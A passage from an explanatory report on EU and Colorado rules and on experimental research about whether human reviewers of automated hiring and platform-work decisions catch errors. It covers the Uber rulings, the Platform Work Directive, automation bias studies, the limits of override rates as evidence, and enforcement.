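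In October 2023, the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not followed the order in the case of two drivers, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU. The two drivers still did not have a proper explanation six months after winning on appeal. The penalty was to grow by €4,000 for each further day that Uber did not comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

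### The fine of August 2026

A separate case, which began with complaints from 171 drivers in France, led to a much larger fine. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* (2026). The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without meaningful human involvement, and that Uber had not told them enough about this.

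Uber disputes the findings and the size of the fine. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never automated permanent deactivations, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. Hunton reports that Uber has appealed and, according to the authority, has since changed its practices.

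The case raises the question of when the review has to happen, which the 2023 rulings did not focus on. The authority also treated temporary deactivation by software alone as a breach. If the appeal fails on this point, a platform could not defend an automatic suspension by showing that an employee looked at it a few days later, because the driver would already have lost those days' income. The same would apply to Jonas if software moved him to worse-paid shifts immediately and Petra confirmed the change only at the end of the month, at least if the loss was large enough to count as a significant effect.

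### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), the Platform Work Directive, sets stricter rules for companies that organise work through an app or website. Its rules on human oversight also protect self-employed people. The directive does not cover Jonas, who works in an ordinary call centre.

Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive deals with the system as a whole. A platform must oversee the effects of decisions that its automated systems take or support, and evaluate them at least every two years with workers' representatives. It needs enough people with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions, and it may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing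 the system or ceasing to use it.

Article 10(5) of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. The recitals, which explain the directive's aims, count limits on a worker's access to assignments as a restriction. It is less clear whether an algorithm restricts an account when it merely offers a rider fewer orders each week.

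Article 11 gives workers the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported, and to discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. For the most serious decisions, including a refusal to pay for work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must send a reasoned written reply within two weeks.

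If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. The correction is due within two weeks of the decision, but the reply to a request for review is due within two weeks of the request. If these deadlines are read literally, a driver who requests a review on the tenth day after the decision may get a reply ten days after the correction was due.

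Article 11 also excludes "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaint rules. Some self-employed drivers who sell their services to consumers may fall into this group. Article 10 has no such exception.

The National Law Review compares the directive's oversight rule with the AI Act's. Both require competent, trained people with authority, but the rules differ more than this similarity suggests.

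| | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Directive, Articles 10 and 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | High-risk AI systems | Platforms' automated monitoring and decision-making systems, AI or not |
| Who has the duties | Provider and employer | Platform |
| Reviewers | Competence, training, authority and support | Competence, training, authority, sufficient numbers and protection from reprisals |
| Automation bias | Provider must enable awareness of it | Not mentioned |
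| Decision by a person | Not required for each employment decision | Required for suspension, termination and equivalent harm |
| Checking the effects | Employer monitors the system | Evaluation at least every two years, with workers' representatives |
| Worker's own rights | None in these two articles | Explanation, contact person and review |

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but not a right to have someone review them. Articles 14 and 26 also lack the directive's protection from reprisals. That protection might matter more to Petra, whose superiors count how many flags she dismisses, than another training course.

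The AI Act deals more with what the reviewer sees on screen than the Platform Work Directive does. The directive requires a human to take the decision but doesn't say how much that person must know or do, and it doesn't require system designers to help reviewers notice errors. An employee who approves a list of suspensions without checking it has formally decided each one. Workers can use the Amsterdam ruling to argue that this is not enough, but that ruling interpreted the GDPR, and the courts have yet to decide whether the same test applies to Article 10(5) of the directive.

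### Which countries met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Stawiska's EUobserver report *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers* (2026). 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian article based on the same count, adds that about ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had carried out parts of the directive.

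Some reports name only three countries because they date from just before the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch (2026), in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, did not yet count Lithuania. At that point, eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had said France would be late. The European Commission can now take the late states to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine them.

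Until a country adopts its law, a driver there generally can't rely on the directive in a dispute with a private platform. The driver can still use the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did, and any protection in national employment law. A country that meets the deadline won't necessarily have a good law, because each national text now determines who counts as a human decision-maker and how quickly a platform must correct a mistake.

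## Measures meant to make reviewers more effective

The Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide whether to suspend a driver, and Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to give overseers training and authority. Even when an employer follows both rules, the reviewer can still approve a wrong score. Researchers have tested several measures that might prevent this, and each, if it works, does so by giving reviewers something they lack.

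### What a reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) combine law, psychology, philosophy and computer science. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person can do this only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means being able to change the outcome. Ana's recruiter has it for the applicants on her list, but not for Ana, who is below the 65% cut-off. Whoever set the cut-off has that power in her case. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", which only seem to offer a choice. A "reconsider" button would be one if nobody opened the applications that recruiters flagged with it.

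Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well. The recruiter doesn't need to understand the software's code if she knows that it compares words and she can read the CV herself. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14(4) mentions the system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much. A recruiter who fully understands the score will still miss a false employment gap that the parser created.

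Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive. If the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, even a conscientious recruiter will not meet this condition.

Reviewers have fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risks. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who has to invite only the best candidates and also prevent unfairness. The two duties conflict if the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 paper based on co-design workshops, accepts that designers can't stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. Article 14 barely addresses intentions.

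Sterz and colleagues hold that someone with the first three of these is morally responsible for the outcome. On this view, it would be unfair to blame the recruiter for Ana's rejection. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports a drone experiment in which overseers without a meaningful choice felt they knew less, and had contributed less to a crash, than overseers who had one.

These conditions are hard to use as a test because words like "sufficient" and "fitting" leave open how much is enough. Dell'Acqua's recruiters seemed to meet all four, and only their results showed that something was missing.

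### Warnings and training

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of notice on 93 people, nine in ten of them students. Participants played HR professionals and had up to ten minutes to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two posts. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers had built three errors into each set of ratings. The dashboard overrated two people who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister", much as Ana's tool did not recognise "salary administration". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' profiles.

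One group read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all relevant information. Another read that the GDPR required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it. A control group read only about how the dashboard worked.

| Average per participant | Control group | Warned about errors | Told they were responsible |
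|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profile pages opened, first post | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants picked (of 5), first post | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Right applicants picked (of 5), second post | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of their decisions (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The warning led people to check more, but they did not make significantly better choices. For the second post, the only significant increase was in checking transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot, which did not contain the errors. The notice about responsibility made people feel more responsible but did not significantly change how much they checked or whom they picked.

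The task was easy, which left little room for improvement, and a study of this size could miss a modest effect. Participants who opened more profile pages did pick more of the right applicants, but this may be because careful people do both. The warned group also thought their decisions were better, although there was no measurable improvement. Clicking through a few extra pages may make recruiters feel that they have done their checking.

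A warning takes only seconds to read, and Kupfer and colleagues recommend repeating it regularly. But it can make decisions less accurate if it leads people to override more recommendations, both right and wrong. Suppose that a system is right 80% of the time, and a recruiter overrides 40% of its wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. Her decisions are also right 80% of the time. If a warning raises these rates to 60% and 20%, she catches 50% more errors, but her accuracy falls to 76%.

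Training has produced better results outside hiring. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to check the system did better than people who were only prompted to check it. In process-control experiments, people who experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. This helps only if their reliance falls mainly in cases where the system is wrong. Training also takes hours, and Sterz and colleagues note that its benefits have varied across studies.

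### A test of unconscious associations

An implicit association test measures how quickly someone sorts words or pictures into paired categories. Psychologists take faster sorting when White faces and high-status words share a response key as a sign that the person associates the two. In the American experiment with biased recommendations, some participants took a five-minute version before choosing candidates, and others took it afterwards.

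The University of Washington's press release says that "bias dropped 13%" when the test came first, but the paper by Wilson and colleagues supports a narrower claim. For well-paid jobs, participants who took the test first were more likely to put a majority of Black or Hispanic candidates on the shortlist, by 13.0% and 12.7% respectively (apparently percentage points). For Asian candidates, the change was in low-paid jobs, where participants who took the test first favoured them 12.6% less often. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how much a job's status affected participants' choices, but none of the separate comparisons was significant.

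The 13% is also an average over all the kinds of advice in the experiment, including no advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased recommendation. Participants' test scores did not predict their choices, so Wilson and colleagues suggest that other reminders of stereotypes might work as well.

The test takes only five minutes, but nobody in the experiment screened candidates days or weeks later, when its effect might have worn off. If the test simply moves people towards candidates who don't fit the stereotype, it could also add to the imbalance when the tool already favours those candidates. It also wouldn't help Ana, whose problem is vocabulary.

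### Explanations of the score

*Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice* (Cecil, Lermer and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,403 students and HR employees. Each participant read 16 CVs and decided whether each applicant met the criteria for head of quality management at a car company. Half of the applicants were suitable. Some participants received yes-or-no advice on each CV, and a quarter of this advice was wrong.

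Three of the experiments, all with students, tested explanations. In two of them, a heatmap coloured the words in the CV that had supposedly mattered most to the software. In the third, a bar for each criterion showed how far the applicant met it, and was green if they met it fully and red if not. When every bar was green but the verdict was "not suitable", the mistake should have been easy to recognise.

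| Correct decisions | No advice | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, 60 seconds per CV | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| Heatmap, no time limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| Bars for each criterion | 72.0% | 72.6% | 74.3% |

Participants who saw either kind of explanation did not make significantly better decisions than those who saw only the advice. No group did better than the system itself, which was right 75% of the time. Participants who received advice overrode about 62% of the wrong recommendations and 22 or 23% of the right ones, so they were about 2.7 times as likely to override a wrong one. That is slightly short of the factor of 3 they needed to improve on this system, which made three right recommendations for every wrong one.

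The bars also made participants more confident when the advice was wrong, by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale compared with those who saw only the verdict. They made no difference to confidence when the advice was right. Cecil and colleagues suggest that the bars helped people notice mistakes and override them with more confidence. If so, participants who saw the bars should also have overridden wrong advice more often, but they did not do so to any measurable extent. Cecil and colleagues also cite research outside hiring in which explanations increased people's reliance on wrong advice.

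HR employees did no better than students when given only the advice. In an earlier experiment in the series, 242 HR employees with an average of three years' experience were right 68% of the time without advice and 56% of the time when the advice was wrong.

Explanations take time to read, and some participants found the heatmaps overwhelming. An explanation is most likely to help if checking it takes less effort than reading the whole CV. "Low score because the word 'payroll' is missing" would let Ana's recruiter find the mistake in seconds. A two-page heatmap gives her more to look at and may not highlight the word that matters.

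Breaking the score into its parts also did little to improve selection in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment. Half the participants saw one percentage per applicant, and the others saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The second group spent longer on the overview page (for the first post, 181 seconds against 106) but did not pick more of the right applicants.

### Judging first and hiding names

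A score can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. Sterz and colleagues describe how a high risk score for a defendant makes a judge look for information that fits it. One remedy they discuss is to make people think about a case for some time before they decide, which seems to partly reduce anchoring but also makes people like the system less. Another is to show the score only after the reviewer has reached her own judgement.

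There is little evidence from hiring. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw an automated ranking before reading about the candidates were less satisfied with their decisions than people who read first. This does not show that their decisions were worse. Cecil and colleagues cite research in which advice shifted people's answers towards it even after they had made up their minds, so hiding the score at first may reduce its influence without removing it.

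For a shortlist of 50, judging first need not add much time, since a careful recruiter would spend about two and a half hours reading the applications anyway. But a place on the shortlist is itself a recommendation, and she knows that the tool selected everyone on it. To judge without an anchor, she would have to read the 50 applications without scores and in random order, mixed with others from below the cut-off. With the sample of 95 rejected applications from the earlier example, this would take seven and a quarter hours in total. She would also read applications from some people like Ana without knowing that the tool had rejected them.

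The recruiter's judgement may also be no better than the score, as in the Monash experiment. A recruiter who has already written down "no" may stick to that decision even when a high score is correct. The European professionals may have stuck to their stated preferences in the same way.

Software can hide names without taking up recruiters' time, and hiding them closed the gap between men's and women's ratings in the 2024 technology experiment. It works less well if other details give the same information. Wilson and colleagues signalled race partly through membership of groups such as a Haitian American heritage club, which would stay on a CV after the name was removed. The employer also has to hide names from the software, because a language model that knows the name may write a different summary. At Jobindex, recruiters saw no names, yet the top of the AI's list still favoured men. Recruiters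 who see no names can't see this imbalance, so someone else has to check for it.

### A second reviewer or fewer cases

The AI Act requires a second reviewer as a safeguard for some biometric systems. The experimental evidence on whether a second person helps comes from flight simulation, where, according to Kupfer and colleagues, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. One explanation is that people make less effort when they share responsibility, whether with a colleague or a machine.

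Two independent reviewers can make decisions worse, depending on how the employer combines their views. For example, two recruiters like the one above might each override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones from a system that is right 80% of the time.

| Rule | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recruiter decides | 40% | 10% | 80.0% |
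| Either of two can override | 64% | 19% | 77.6% |
| Both must agree to override | 16% | 1% | 82.4% |

Requiring both recruiters to agree gives the most accurate decisions, but it leaves 84% of the system's errors in place, including most wrong rejections. An employer that cares more about wrong rejections than about wasted interviews might let either recruiter invite an applicant but require both to agree before rejecting one the tool recommends. Two full readings of the shortlist take five hours. The results above depend on the second recruiter not seeing the first one's decision.

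Giving each reviewer fewer cases should help them stay attentive. The Monash evaluators' scores became less informative as the day went on, and Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion and time pressure among the obstacles to good oversight. But in Cecil and colleagues' experiments, extra time made little difference when the advice was wrong. Participants given a minute per CV were right 61% of the time, and those with no limit were right 62% of the time. These were separate groups of students, and none of them had already done a day's work.

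Employers can reduce caseloads by hiring more recruiters or by having software decide which cases a person needs to see. Sterz and colleagues mention a tool that would set aside applicants whose evaluation was obviously fair. They also mention conformal prediction, in which a system gives a set of possible answers built to include the right one in, say, 95% of cases. The system decides if the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses if it contains several. For certain tasks outside hiring, restricting people's choice this way made the joint decisions more accurate.

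In screening, the set would contain "invite", "reject" or both, and the recruiter would see only the applicants whose set contained both. The 95% is an average over all applicants, so the remaining 5% could include everyone who wrote "salary administration". To set the method up, the employer needs past cases where the right answer is known, and it rarely has these for people it rejected. Article 22 of the GDPR may also restrict the decisions the system makes alone.

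### Feedback on outcomes

The European professionals had wanted feedback on their decisions, but brief practice with feedback has not prevented over-reliance. Cecil and colleagues gave participants detailed feedback on two practice CVs, and Dell'Acqua gave it on a dozen applications, but people in both studies still followed wrong advice afterwards.

In real hiring, feedback arrives months later and covers only the people the company hired. A recruiter may hear that a payroll clerk she hired did the job badly, but she never learns that an applicant she rejected would have done it well. She may therefore become stricter with everyone, even when the tool's main fault is that it rejects too many suitable people.

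Kupfer and colleagues propose putting deliberate errors into the system and pointing them out when reviewers overlook them, but they did not test the idea. A recruiter's list might include an invented applicant with excellent experience and a score of 40%. At three minutes each, five invented applicants would take her 15 minutes, and someone would have to write convincing CVs for them and remove them before they take a real person's place. Recruiters who expect traps may also start to override correct scores, so the planted cases should include some that the tool has scored correctly.

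### Oversight by the organisation

Most of these measures try to change how recruiters behave, and their effects in hiring experiments have been small or uncertain. Ben Green, as summarised by Sterz and colleagues, doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably. He calls for institutions to take on more of the oversight, and for evidence that people can oversee these systems before a law relies on them to do so.

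One argument for oversight by the organisation is that whoever chooses the tool and sets the cut-off, such as the head of HR, can help the 950 applicants whom the recruiter never sees. An organisation can also compare thousands of decisions, while one recruiter sees too few to notice that applicants from certain postcodes always score badly.

Before using a tool, an employer could have its recruiters use it to review applications whose right answers the employer already knows, including some with wrong scores. It should also test the tool alone and the recruiters alone, and compare the results. Wilson and colleagues write that outside fairness audits of hiring systems are extremely rare. In their article for Brookings, they call for funding for impact assessments and for rules that cover unintentional harm.

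Rules on when recruiters may override the tool could make their overrides more accurate, and might have prevented some of those that Hoffman, Kahn and Li attributed to managers' bias or error. A rule might allow an override if the CV shows equivalent experience in other words, a foreign diploma the tool can't read or a good reason for an employment gap, but not because a candidate "didn't seem hungry enough". Nobody can list every good reason in advance, so recruiters need a way to propose new ones.

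Someone should review the cases where recruiters overrode the tool, so that the provider learns of faults that several recruiters have corrected by hand. But Sterz and colleagues warn that people who have to file a report after an override may avoid overriding. Asking for a one-line reason for every decision, including those that follow the tool, removes this incentive to agree with it. If each reason takes half a minute to write, a shortlist of 50 takes 25 minutes longer to review.

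Organisations may also lack fitting intentions. A company that bought the software to save 47 hours per vacancy has little reason to look hard for people the software missed, and a manager who chose the product may not want to hear that it fails. The Platform Work Directive addresses this partly by involving workers' representatives in the evaluation. The experiments have mostly tested individuals, so there is little direct evidence that oversight by an organisation catches more errors.

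Wilson and colleagues want to keep people in the decision because of their flexibility, accountability and moral capacity. A test before use covers only the mistakes that someone thought of. If nobody thought of "salary administration", the first person who can notice the problem is a recruiter who knows payroll work and has Ana's CV open. The recruiter needs the authority to invite Ana that day, because a fix in the next software version would come too late for Ana.

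## How an employer can show that review is real

An employer's override rate, the share of AI recommendations that its reviewers reject, is easy to calculate but is weak evidence of good oversight. If the recruiter opens Ana's CV and invites her despite the 58%, the employer's records will contain one override. An inspector or a court may take overrides as a sign that recruiters make up their own minds, so an employer may want to present its rate as evidence.

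### Why the override rate proves so little

A very low override rate limits how much review can have improved accuracy, since reviewers who override 1% of recommendations can make the decisions at most one percentage point more accurate than the system's. But the rate alone can't show whether they are rubber-stamping or carefully checking an excellent system. A higher rate is just as ambiguous, because reviewers who override equally often can improve the decisions or make them worse.

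An employer would need to know which recommendations were wrong to tell such reviewers apart. Suppose two reviewers each handle 200 recommendations, of which 40 are wrong, and each overrides 20.

| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden (of 40) | 16 | 4 |
| Right recommendations overridden (of 160) | 4 | 16 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 172 (86%) | 148 (74%) |

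The system alone would have been right 80% of the time. The second reviewer overrode one in ten of the wrong recommendations and one in ten of the right ones, so she would have done about as well by overriding one in ten at random. Her 20 overrides could have left accuracy anywhere between 70% and 90%, depending on which recommendations she overrode.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to human oversight. Psychologists use the theory to study how well people detect a faint signal, such as a tumour on an X-ray. In oversight, the signal is an error in the system's output. A reviewer scores a hit when she overrides a wrong recommendation and raises a false alarm when she overrides a right one. Both counts depend on her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and her response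 bias, meaning her general readiness to call something an error.

The usual measure of sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate), where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96). The first reviewer has a hit rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 2.5%, so her *d′* is −0.25 + 1.96 = 1.71. The second reviewer's rates are both 10%, so her *d′* is 0.

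A third reviewer could be as good as the first at telling right recommendations from wrong ones but much readier to override. She might catch 32 of the 40 errors and wrongly override 31 of the right recommendations. Her decisions would then be 80.5% correct, hardly better than the system's. But she would catch twice as many errors as the first reviewer, and an employer that worries mainly about wrong rejections might prefer her.

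The same calculation can be applied to the explanation experiments by Cecil and colleagues, whose participants had a *d′* of roughly 1.1. If they had required stronger suspicion before overriding, they could have overridden about 31% of the wrong recommendations instead of 62%, and 6% of the right ones instead of 22 or 23%. They would then have been right about 78% of the time, compared with the system's 75%. This assumes that the theory's standard bell curves fit their judgements. If they do, the participants could spot errors well enough to improve on the system but were too quick to act on weak suspicions.

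A law that names only automation bias may encourage overcorrection. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that providers have an incentive to make reviewers overcorrect, for instance by displaying doubts about the system's reliability. The false alarms would then harm employers and applicants. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law's emphasis could reflect a choice to tolerate human error as long as humans keep the power to decide.

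### What the other measures can show

An employer can't calculate *d′* from its ordinary records, because it doesn't know which rejected applicants were suitable. Several other measures each partly overcome this problem.

**Time per case** can show that no review took place. A recruiter who confirms a rejection three seconds after the previous one has not read the CV. Long times prove much less, since the page may have been open while she was on the phone. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters using the weaker system spent ten extra seconds per application but were only as accurate as the system. Records of which documents she opened are more informative, but in a study by Kupfer and colleagues, participants who were warned about errors opened nearly twice as many profile pages without making significantly better choices. Keeping such records also means monitoring the recruiter.

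An employer can measure how much a score influences a recruiter by recording her decision before and after she sees it. Suppose she first judges 200 applications without scores and disagrees with the tool about 50 of them. After seeing the scores, she changes her mind about 45 of those. An employer that recorded only final decisions would see 195 agreements and couldn't separate the 45 changes of mind from the 150 cases where she already agreed. The changes aren't necessarily errors, and if the tool was right in most of the 45 cases, they improved her decisions overall.

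An employer can test recruiters by planting applications with wrong AI scores. It knows the right answers because it wrote the applications. The main difficulty is the small number of cases. If a recruiter catches two of five errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. Catching 16 of 40 narrows the range to between 25% and 57%, but at five errors per vacancy, that takes eight vacancies. The employer can also measure false alarms by including correctly scored applications. Even a large test covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant.

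**Randomly sampling rejected applicants** is the only one of these measures that checks for suitable people below the cut-off. In the earlier example, the tool rejected 950 applicants and the recruiter read 95 of their applications. If she finds seven suitable people, the tool has probably rejected between 30 and 140 suitable people in total. If she finds none, there could still be about 30 among the 950.

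"Suitable" here means only that a recruiter judged the applicant suitable after reading the application. A recruiter who doesn't recognise "salary administration" as payroll work would pass over Ana a second time. The employer can get a better measure of suitability by interviewing some of the sampled applicants without telling the interviewer what the tool recommended.

An employer can calculate **selection rates by group** without knowing who was suitable, but has to do so at each stage. Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply, the tool forwards 20 women and 30 men, and the recruiter invites 8 of those women and 12 of those men to interview. She has invited 40% of the forwarded candidates in each group, a parity ratio of 1. But women were only two thirds as likely as men to get from application to interview, entirely because the tool forwarded fewer of them.

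One vacancy usually has too few applicants for such a comparison. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a provider treats a parity ratio below 0.8 as unfair. If three of ten women and four of ten men get an interview, the ratio is 0.75, but one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may reasonably conclude that the process was fair. The same rates among 1,000 women and 1,000 men would be very hard to explain by chance. Even then, the ratio doesn't show whether differences in qualifications explain the gap. The provider's threshold isn't binding either, because a reviewer who has to protect applicants' fundamental rights must follow EU discrimination law, which sets no such figure.

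### What an authority or an applicant can find out

A legal dispute usually concerns a particular rejection, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that psychologists detect automation bias through repeated observations, usually in experiments, and re-enacting an employer's review process for a court would probably cost too much. They expect the parties to rely on expert witnesses, who would examine the conditions of the review. The witnesses could look at what reviewers had been told about automation bias and check the time stamps for signs of poor attention.

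Evidence that review is real depends on what the employer and provider have kept. Under Article 12 of the AI Act, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Providers and employers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination and three more to sue, so six months would usually be enough. In countries with longer deadlines, the logs could be deleted before an applicant makes a claim.

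The logs may also lack the most useful facts. The Act lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including the identity of the people who verified each result, but has no such list for hiring tools. A log could therefore meet the general requirement and still not show whether the recruiter opened Ana's CV. To prove its review was real, an employer will have to record more than the score and the final decision, for example the documents opened and a short reason for the decision.

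Authorities can ask providers for the logs and technical documentation, and employers must cooperate with the authorities. Providers must also be able to demonstrate, on request, that their system complies. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that demonstrating compliance should include checking whether a measure against automation bias works, because Article 14 requires effective oversight. They also consider it plausible that employers share the duty to make reviewers aware of the bias, as far as employers control its causes, such as workload. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, so a court might disagree.

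Ana has no right to the logs themselves. Article 86 of the Act entitles her to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision was based on the output of a high-risk system and has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She would learn from a useful explanation that the tool scored her at 58%, that the cut-off was 65% and that nobody read her application. If a recruiter had read it, the employer could argue that the decision was based on the recruiter's own judgement and that Article 86 didn't apply. Ana would have little evidence to dispute this. She could also use the GDPR's right of access to her data, as the Uber drivers did.

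### Fines and the burden of proof

The maximum fine for breaching Article 26 or the providers' duties, which include Article 14, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. An employer with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, and one with 100 staff and a turnover of €20 million could face up to €600,000. Authorities must consider, among other things, the gravity of the breach, the number of people affected and whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. It will be easier to prove that an employer gave reviewers no training or banned overrides than that a recruiter was inattentive.

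The fine doesn't compensate Ana. She would need a separate claim for that, and discrimination law makes part of the proof easier. Under the EU's equal treatment directives, if a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. This rule does not apply in criminal cases, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts.

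In Danfoss (1989), the Court of Justice held that once a woman had shown that women's average pay was lower than men's across a relatively large number of employees, an employer with a completely opaque pay system had to prove that the system was not discriminatory. In Meister (2012), a software developer of Russian origin who had twice been rejected for the same post asked whom the company had hired. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that a national court could consider the employer's refusal to disclose anything when deciding whether to presume discrimination. An employer that can't explain a score is in a similar position, though the Court has yet to rule on a hiring algorithm.

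Selection rates could help establish the presumption, but Laux and Ruschemeier note that EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context and judges' intuition. A recruiter's careful review of the shortlist would be a poor defence if the disparity arose at the cut-off. The rules help Ana only if the score put her at a disadvantage because of a protected characteristic. Preferring "payroll" to "salary administration" is not discrimination in itself, but it could be indirect discrimination if, for example, the people who use the second term are mostly of foreign origin and the employer can't justify the preference.

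No similar rule applies to poor oversight itself. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have let courts presume that certain breaches caused the harm, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

### Who will enforce the rules

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate authorities to supervise AI systems, and many were late. The Act lets each country choose which authority supervises hiring tools. Spain created a special agency, AESIA. Italy chose its national cybersecurity agency, Denmark its Agency for Digital Government, and Ireland a group of existing regulators. The German government proposed the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documentation that the Act requires. None of these authorities or bodies has yet enforced Articles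 14 and 26 against an employer or a provider of hiring tools, because the duties don't apply until December 2027.

### Colorado's presumption

The US state of Colorado takes a different approach to proving that review is real. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state's Department of Law adopted rules on 19 November 2026 for a new law on automated decisions, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including hiring.

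*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, by the recruitment writer Staney (2026), quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2, which presumes that a score, rank or recommendation about a person influenced the decision if it was "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process". In a Rule 6.3 example, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

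The evidence that counts is close to what Article 26 requires of overseers. The person must have analysed substantial information other than the tool's output, with enough time, authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output" also counts (ADMT means automated decision-making technology). The National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) reports that under the October draft, the presumption arose only if the decision matched the output. Under the adopted text, seeing the output is enough to raise the presumption, and a mismatch helps the employer rebut it. Counting a mismatch in the employer's favour makes sense for a single decision, but a general record of mismatches would favour both reviewers in the example equally, although one of them made the decisions worse.

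Applicants whom no recruiter sees are covered too. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a tool may also materially influence a decision if the employer uses the tool's output to filter or narrow the information it considers.

In Colorado, an employer that rebuts the presumption with proof of real review shows that the tool didn't materially influence the decision, so the duties tied to that influence don't apply. In the EU, the tool stays high-risk however thoroughly the recruiter reviews its recommendations, and proof of real review only helps to show that the employer has complied.

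Where the Colorado law does apply, the employer must describe the tool's role to a rejected applicant within 30 days. If the applicant asks for a human review, the employer must complete it within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it, as Staney reports. Employers may refuse if the review would not be commercially reasonable, but they must support the refusal with specific evidence. Applicants can't sue under the new law, since only the Attorney General can enforce it, and companies have 60 days to correct a breach.

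Enforcement in Colorado is on hold as well. The AI company xAI has challenged the law in federal court. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the judge to block the law. Under a court order, the Attorney General can't enforce it until 14 days after the judge rules on that request.
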